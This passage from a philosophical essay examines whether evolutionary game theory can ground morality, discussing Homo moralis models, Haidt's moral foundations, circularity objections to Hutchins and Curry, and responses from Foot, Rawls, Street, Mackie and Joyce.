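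The difference appears when people ought to do different things. Two castaways who can each build a signal tower illustrate one of the games that Akdeniz and colleagues analyse. Passing ships see only the taller tower. Each castaway gets 4 times the height of the taller tower, minus the square of her own tower's height. A coin toss decides who builds the taller one.

| Both castaways are | Taller tower | Shorter tower | Average payoff |
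|---|---|---|---|
| ***Homo moralis* with *k* = 1** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ***Homo moralis* with *k* = 1/2** | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| **Altruists with weight 1/2** | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |

The Kantian castaways waste effort on a second tower because each considers what would happen if neither of them built anything. At *k* = 1 they ignore the coin and build two equal towers, while the altruists build one good tower. Suppose individuals meet their own type half the time. A few altruists among Kantians with *k* = 1/2 average 6.5, which is more than the Kantians average, so the altruists displace them. A few such Kantians among altruists also average 6.5, but the altruists average more, so the Kantians die out. A Kantian could object that the castaways are testing the wrong rule, and that they would avoid the waste if both followed the rule "Build if the coin chooses you, and otherwise rest". The objection is reasonable,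 but it brings back the old problem of how to describe an act before we test it.

Akdeniz and colleagues also found a counterexample to the theorem as Alger and Weibull stated it, in which a newcomer who varies her behaviour slightly earns 3.7512 while the established *Homo moralis* earns 3.75. They consider this failure minor and explain how to repair it. The signal-tower problem is more serious because it arises whenever people can coordinate on different roles, which they do all the time.

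They then ask whether the model fits humans. In the model, morality evolves because similar players tend to meet each other and because players don't know what their partners want. If this explains human morality, humans should stand out in both respects. Yet human groups are about as genetically distinct from each other as those of other primates, and baboons also distinguish relatives from others. Humans recognise more kinds of relative than chimpanzees, whose males favour their maternal brothers but not their paternal ones. Human groups also differ more in culture than in genes, which might help similar people meet. But moral concern extends to people who are not related to us. Humans are also exceptionally good at working out what others want, so human morality seems especially unlikely to depend on not knowing this.

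Competition between relatives is another difficulty. If relatives compete as often as they cooperate, an individual who helps a relative also helps a rival, and the advantage of helping can disappear. All of this evidence is indirect, and Akdeniz and colleagues call the overall picture "mixed at best". They doubt that the model explains how people who reason like *Homo moralis* evolved, though they don't deny that some people reason this way.

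### When morality overrides everything else

Many people think moral duty outweighs every other consideration. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) studies what happens when evolution produces players who treat it that way. The players meet at random and play games in which each has two options. Each player acts on her real payoffs, measured in offspring, plus a moral adjustment, such as a bonus for outcomes in which both get similar amounts. The paper defines five adjustments, one for each concern that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues regard as a foundation of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A morality is stable if those who hold it do at least as well as everyone else when a small group adopts a different one.

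Every game has at least two stable moralities, so evolution may produce moral agents who disagree. In Alger and Weibull's model, by contrast, everyone is moral in the same way and to the same degree.

Avataneo and colleagues use the term "moral overdrive" for an adjustment so large that the real payoffs no longer affect the player's choice. Each of the five moralities can be stable in overdrive in at least one game. But in all of these games, a stable morality in overdrive leaves the population with no more offspring than it would have in the equilibrium that selfish players reach. The prisoner's dilemma helps show why. If everyone felt bound to cooperate no matter what, they would all get 2 instead of 1, but a few defectors would each get 3 by playing against them and would multiply. A morality that required everyone to defect would survive, but it would leave people no better off than selfishness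 does. Some stable moralities do improve on the selfish outcome, but only while players still respond to the real payoffs. Fairness and loyalty are enough to achieve every improvement that a stable morality can bring.

The theorem covers games with two options, and Avataneo and colleagues extend it only partly to larger ones. It is also not evidence against an overriding duty, since people might have such a duty even if obeying it left them with fewer children. Strict Kantians can accept the result because they never claimed that doing one's duty is advantageous. The result is more awkward for Hutchins, who wants moral codes both to be stable equilibria that benefit those who adopt them and to bind agents whose payoffs favour breaking them.

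## Is the argument circular, and does it favour its author's morality?

Hutchins hopes that agents who keep revising their moral codes will settle on a stable one that humans would call "good". But people would judge that code, and so the apparent success of his method, by moral views they already held, and Hutchins held such views before he began. A sceptic may therefore suspect that the argument is circular, or that Hutchins steered it towards a morality he already accepted.

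Critics who call the argument circular may mean that its author put the conclusion into a definition, accepted a derivation because he liked its result, or tested evolved intuitions only against other evolved intuitions.

### Morality by definition

Hutchins's argument in *Morality as cooperation part I* comes close to being circular. He says that, according to the theory, good behaviour is whatever helps a society cooperate more effectively. If "good" simply means that, nobody needs to study history to learn that good behaviour is cooperative. But he also predicts that people will not moralise matters that make no difference to the group's survival, such as whether someone prefers chocolate or vanilla, and that prediction could be wrong.

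Curry and colleagues also give a reason for their prediction that sounds circular. They say that if "morals" is our name for solutions to cooperation problems, people will call those solutions moral. But their study of 60 societies was not circular, because they used game theory to decide which conduct was cooperative and then looked separately for words such as "duty" and "virtue". They could have found a society that despised conduct they had classed as cooperative, such as courage.

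The danger of circularity is greater when Curry and colleagues discuss apparent exceptions. They expect people to condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of larger cooperation, as when loyal thieves rob a bank together. Bloom, one of their critics, asked about utilitarians who deny any special duty to relatives, and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers, who may be inventing new morals that will fail because they are not stable solutions. They also suggest that people think bestiality shameful because it signals that a man can't attract a mate. A researcher with enough freedom to reinterpret cases like these could make the theory true by definition.

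They make a different mistake in answering the philosopher David Wong, who thinks that a worthwhile life includes more than cooperation. They agree, but say that separating cooperative goals from the rest lets us distinguish morally good ways of living from morally bad ones. Earlier they used "morally good" to mean what people in the 60 societies approved of, but here they use it to judge how people should live. The data don't support that judgement, because evidence that people admire obedience, for example, doesn't show that they are right to admire it.

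A reader raised the basic difficulty in a comment on the political theorist Larry Arnhart's blog post *Nihilism as Disappointed Platonism* (2013), asking whether we should cooperate when our group is doing something harmful. If we should cooperate only in moral projects, we need to know what is moral before we know when to cooperate, so cooperation can't define morality.

One solution is to narrow the definition. *How Morality as Cooperation Can Help Resolve Moral Disputes*, a draft posted on a philosophy forum, counts behaviour as universally moral if it solves cooperation problems "without exploiting others". This condition rules out a well-organised slave raid. But it needs a separate justification, because the draft's evidence is that cooperation explains past and present moral norms, and many of those norms helped one group exploit another.

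### Liking the answer

Hutchins writes of "deriving, debugging, and improving" moral systems. Debugging a program requires some idea of what it should do, and Hutchins has one. Before he explains how his agents reason, he lists the judgements their reasoning should ideally produce.

Hutchins does something similar with rescue cases. In one, a firefighter with time to clear only one door saves five people instead of one. In another, a doctor kills a healthy patient and uses her organs to save five others. Most people approve of the firefighter and condemn the doctor. Hutchins's test of universalisability gives the same answers, and he counts this in its favour. If the killing had passed, he would presumably have looked for a mistake in the test.

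Looking for a mistake would have been sensible. A physicist who derived that stones fall upwards would do the same, but she could check her result by dropping a stone, whereas Hutchins can check his only against moral opinions. He can reasonably use them, as long as he doesn't also claim that his conclusions rest on first principles alone.

Using popular opinion as a check also makes it hard to learn anything new. Hutchins notices that "love thine enemy" fits his theory badly, but adds that even devout Christians have rarely practised it. That is a fair defence of a theory about which rules people follow, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to love their enemies.

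### Checking one intuition against another

Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. Someone who tests one evolved intuition against another may be doing the same thing. If Hutchins is right about the origins of morality, people condemn the doctor partly because groups did better when their members trusted each other. His test is also based on what would be good for the group, so its agreement with people's reactions is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses.

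Richards is open about relying on evolved motives. If a beggar comes to the door, we can use reason to work out whether he is honest and whether a charity would help him more. But Richards thinks we will still give him money only if he arouses our social instincts. On this view, we use reason to find ways of achieving ultimate ends that natural selection has given us, so we can criticise one of our ends only by appealing to another.

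Some such criticism still has value, because sympathy and suspicion of strangers probably evolved for different reasons and so needn't share the same errors. A man brought up to despise a neighbouring people may change his mind after nursing one of them through an illness. Most of us would say he has corrected a prejudice, but his old friends might say sentiment has clouded his judgement. To decide who is right, we need a reason to trust one response more than the other, and their evolutionary origins don't give us one.

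### Kropotkin, Singer and Arnhart

An argument that isn't circular can still depend on a premise that its author chose for the conclusion it supports. The history of Darwinian politics gives good reason to look for such premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions appeals to evolution for free-market capitalism and for male dominance. People have also used evolution to support anarchism, the political left and conservatism.

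The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote *Mutual Aid* (1902) in answer to the biologist Thomas Huxley, who had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. Travelling through Siberia in the 1860s, Kropotkin had seen animals struggle against snow and cold far more than against each other, and he argued that those that helped each other survived best. He found the same habit in tribes, villages and medieval guilds, and thought that the modern state had weakened it. But states also solve cooperation problems, as Hobbes insisted. To justify anarchism, Kropotkin also needs the premise that the cooperation people arrange for themselves is better than the cooperation rulers impose.

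In *A Darwinian Left* (1999), Peter Singer argues that people tend to be self-interested, though they will make sacrifices for others under the right conditions, and that the left has been wrong to treat human nature as almost infinitely malleable. He warns that a selfish tendency isn't right just because it is natural. His goal of reducing suffering, especially among the poor and weak, comes from his ethics, and he uses biology to help choose the means.

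Arnhart, who wrote *Darwinian Conservatism* (2005), argues that human beings have twenty natural desires and that happiness is satisfying them as fully as possible over a whole life. He uses this account to defend the family, private property and limited government. His extra premise is that the good is the desirable. He also has to decide what to do when these desires conflict, because his list includes social status and war as well as friendship and parental care.

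| | Taken from evolution | Extra premise | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kropotkin** | Animals that help each other survive better | Voluntary cooperation is better than imposed cooperation | Anarchism |
| **Singer** | People are self-interested but can cooperate | We should reduce suffering, especially among the weak | The left |
| **Arnhart** | Humans share twenty natural desires | The good is the desirable | Conservatism |

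Some of the disagreement is factual. Kropotkin and Singer differ about how readily people cooperate without being made to, for example. But Singer and Arnhart could agree on every fact of biology and still disagree about how much to tax the rich. Some academic moral theories that are not political also draw on evolution. Walsh's *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error* uses it while defending a version of moral realism based on care ethics, which emphasises caring relationships.

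### Gewirth's problem of specificity

In 1986 Gewirth called this kind of difficulty the problem of specificity, and it was the basis of his objection to Richards about murderous impulses. According to Richards, Gewirth thought that a cause that explains two contrary things explains neither.

Gewirth's objection is too strong as a point about explanation. Gravity explains both why a stone sinks in water and why a cork rises, once we know their densities, and Richards's appeal to different selection pressures works the same way. The objection is more convincing as a point about justification. If an evolutionary history were enough to justify a motive, it would justify murderous motives as well as kind ones.

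Richards's other reply is that altruistic motives cannot produce immoral acts. He counts an act as moral if the agent intends to benefit the community and acts from that motive. This definition answers the charge of vagueness by picking out one set of evolved motives, but it also makes his reply true by definition.

Gewirth also asked what evolution adds if careful deliberation could lead people to the same principle without it. Richards answered that evolution explains why deliberation leads them there. That may be true, but then deliberation provides whatever justification the principle has.

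### Could the method surprise its author?

One way to test a method for bias is to ask whether it can produce a verdict that its author rejects. Suppose a sound method would match its author's views on eight moral questions out of ten, while a method he adjusts as he goes along would always match them. If you start out thinking the two kinds equally likely and then see five verdicts, all of which he likes, the chance that the method is sound falls from 50 to about 25 per cent. A single unwelcome verdict that he let stand would show that he wasn't adjusting the method, though the method might still be wrong for some other reason.

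Scott Alexander's *Contra Huemer On Morals* applies a test like this to Huemer's argument that the spread of liberal values is evidence for their truth. In the dialogue, Berenice points out that by 1750 Europeans had been colonising other countries for centuries, so someone using Huemer's method then might have declared colonialism an objective moral truth. Her opponent replies that today's changes, such as women's rights and free speech, all point in the same direction. Berenice answers that clothes have also become steadily plainer since Louis XIV, and nobody infers that plain clothes are objectively correct. Huemer's method can therefore lead to conclusions he would reject, though only when people in other periods use it, which suggests that it tends to favour whatever morality is spreading at the time.

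The evidence on whether Richards's argument favours his own morality is mixed. Few people would build a theory to show that his Inca priest was a good man. But he also imagines that altruism might die out and people might come to call "if it feels good, do it" the highest moral principle, and he says they would then be moral in name only. Nothing that evolution did to human motives could lead him to accept a different basic principle.

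In *Morality as cooperation part I*, Hutchins reports an unwelcome implication of his theory, that morality is tribal. But he doesn't conclude that we ought to be tribal. He welcomes the way trade, democracy and the shock of the Second World War have widened people's concern, and hopes it will widen further. His theory can explain this change, because it predicts that the moral sphere will expand to include everyone who cooperates. But it also implies that the sphere could shrink if people stopped needing each other, and he presumably wouldn't welcome that. His approval of the wider sphere therefore seems to come from his own morality.

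It is hard to say what would count as an unwelcome verdict for Arnhart. He thinks Lincoln showed good judgement in opposing the spread of slavery without becoming an abolitionist, but adds that others may dispute this and that no absolute rule can settle it. He is probably right that politics needs judgement, but the more a method leaves to judgement, the more easily its user can reach the conclusions he prefers.

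Gauthier does best on the test of whether a theory reaches conclusions its author dislikes. He admitted that he could justify only part of morality, although he was attached to some of the rest. This makes it hard to accuse him of choosing his conclusions in advance, but it doesn't show that his theory is true, since deciding moral questions by coin toss would also produce conclusions he disliked.

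### Foot's volunteers

Someone who accepts these criticisms can still keep part of the five-step argument. The easiest way is to claim only hypothetical oughts. In 1972 the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that these may be the only moral oughts that give people reasons. She compared morality to etiquette, which has a rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to someone who finds it silly, but it may give him no reason to comply. Similarly, we can call a man cruel and say that he ought to stop without claiming that he is irrational if he doesn't.

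Kant feared that a morality based on what people care about would be too fragile. Foot answered that decent people are more like volunteers than conscripts. The citizens of Leningrad endured the siege out of devotion to their city, and didn't need to believe that reason compelled every possible person to share it.

This response doesn't require anyone to define cooperation as good, and it makes the extra premises explicit. People who care about the poor have different reasons from people who care about tradition. But the response gives up step 5. If the burglar doesn't care about his victims and won't be caught, the argument gives him no reason to stop.

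Arnhart's theory may also blur the difference between immorality and imprudence. He accepts that it yields only hypothetical oughts, which apply to people who want a flourishing life. The political theorist Steven Forde objected that a man who makes a bad investment harms his own flourishing but does nothing morally wrong unless he steals to make up the loss. Arnhart replied that whatever is good for human beings is a moral concern, and that prudence is a virtue. This is consistent, but many people will feel that it loses Forde's distinction.

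Foot later went further, arguing in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that a person without justice is defective in the way that a wolf is if it eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. Forde's comments on Arnhart contain a good reply. A wolf that takes a wrong turn and starves has also failed to live as wolves do, but nobody thinks it has done wrong. Foot would therefore have to explain why some human failures are moral ones.

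### Reflective equilibrium

A second response is to admit that principles and verdicts support each other. Nelson Goodman described logic this way in the 1950s. We reject a rule of inference if it leads to conclusions we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to give up. Rawls later applied the idea to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium.

The caste system produced a total of 209, compared with 200 for equal shares. Someone who believes that the best rules produce the largest total must either accept the caste system or revise her principle. If she is more confident that the system is unjust than that her principle is right, she should revise the principle. In another case, she might instead give up her judgement that a harmless custom is wrong, if she finds that her only objection is a feeling of disgust that probably evolved to protect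 against disease.

This makes Hutchins's interest in a "good" outcome respectable. Rawls was equally open about adjusting his description of the veil of ignorance until it produced principles that fitted his considered judgements. But the author's existing morality then becomes part of the evidence, alongside evolution and game theory, so an argument of this kind doesn't start from morally neutral premises.

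The philosopher Richard Brandt also objected that beliefs don't become credible just because they fit together, since a novelist can make a fictional world perfectly consistent. The judgements we start with need some credibility of their own. Believers in caste who start with enough confidence in their judgements might also reach an equilibrium. Some would change their minds on learning that lower-caste children do just as well at school, but others might not care.

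### Are logic and induction any better off?

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody can justify anything without some circularity. If we ask why the future should resemble the past, the natural answer is that it always has, which assumes the point in dispute. Logic has a similar problem. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts "A" and "If A, then B" but won't accept "B" until Achilles writes down the further premise that B follows from them. When he does, the tortoise asks for another premise, and so on forever.

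Yudkowsky argued in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) that we can't step outside our own minds to examine them, so we should examine them with the best reasoning we have. This differs from assuming a conclusion and then claiming to have proved it, because the examination might change how we think. For example, people used ordinary reasoning to discover that they are overconfident.

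If we may use morality to assess morality, as we use induction to assess induction, then a defender of caste may do the same with his own morality, and it may pass. Logic and induction are different because he already relies on them, as we do. He expects bread to nourish him and infers fire from smoke. He could not manage his life without those habits, but he manages quite well without believing in equality.

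In 1986 Richards compared justifying morality with justifying logic. The philosopher William Hughes objected that rational people don't dispute the basic principles of logic as they dispute those of morality. Richards cited a study of scientists with no training in logic. When the rules were presented schematically, 11 per cent failed to recognise that "A" and "If A, then B" yield "B", and almost 60 per cent failed to recognise that "If A, then B" and "not B" yield "not A".

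These results don't fully answer Hughes. A scientist who misses the second rule will probably accept it after a few examples, such as "if rain always wets the path and the path is dry, it hasn't rained". But a committed egoist can understand every example of altruism and remain an egoist. So we may be entitled to rely on some moral judgements without proof, but then our rivals are entitled to rely on theirs too, unless we can find a mistake they would recognise.

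We can sometimes criticise a morality by its own standards, without assuming a better one. People who burn witches to protect their crops have a reason to stop, because burning witches doesn't protect crops. The villagers who believe in blood feuds also have a reason to stop by their own standards. We can reject many bad moralities this way, but not those of people who understand the facts and have cruel or selfish aims.

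### Reasons from each person's standpoint

Sharon Street accepts that the process can lead different people to different conclusions. On her constructivist view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values, once the person has corrected any factual mistakes and made those values consistent. A mother who values her child's health and learns that the well is poisoned has a reason to fetch water elsewhere, even if she hasn't yet recognised that reason.

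This avoids all three kinds of circularity, because Street doesn't use evolved values as evidence of something independent of them. It also doesn't matter that Singer and Arnhart begin with different values, because each can work out what his own values imply. Evolution explains why the two men still have much in common.

Street discusses the hardest case for her view, an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly consistent. She accepts that he would have most reason to torture. Real people are rarely like that, since nearly everyone cares about somebody and wants to be able to justify themselves to others. The rest of us would also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up. But we couldn't truthfully say that he was overlooking a reason to stop, and an absolute morality would have to give him such a reason.

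### Keeping morality without moral truth

The most drastic response is to stop claiming that moral judgements are true. In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued for an error theory, the view that ordinary moral judgements are all false because in making them we claim an objective authority that nothing in the world has. He still thought that people needed morality to make up for their limited sympathies, and he explained why with a prisoner's dilemma about two soldiers, much like Ullmann-Margalit's. On his view, we can invent moral rules for a purpose and revise them when they serve it badly.

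Joyce defended an error theory in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), before he settled on the more cautious view that moral beliefs lack justification. He suggested that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. A man who wants to get fit might tell himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups a day, although he knows that an occasional forty-nine would do no harm. The thought stops him from making excuses. "I must not steal" could work the same way for someone who knows that honesty usually serves his interests but is easily tempted.

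Morality might well lose its influence if people regarded it as a fiction. In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Ruse (2009) repeats his and Edward O. Wilson's claim that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection" to make people cooperate. If the illusion works by seeming objective, exposing it might do harm. Handfield and Thrasher (2018) give some reason for optimism in *Greenbeards and Signaling*. They accept that believing in objective morality may help people cooperate, but argue that people could cooperate as much as they do without that belief. People go to extremes even for norms that are merely conventional.

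Convention alone may keep most people honest most of the time. The loss is greatest when someone wants to criticise the conventions. An abolitionist in a prosperous, stable slave society could say that slavery offended her and that she wanted different rules, but if Mackie was right, she could not truthfully add that the slaveholders were doing wrong.
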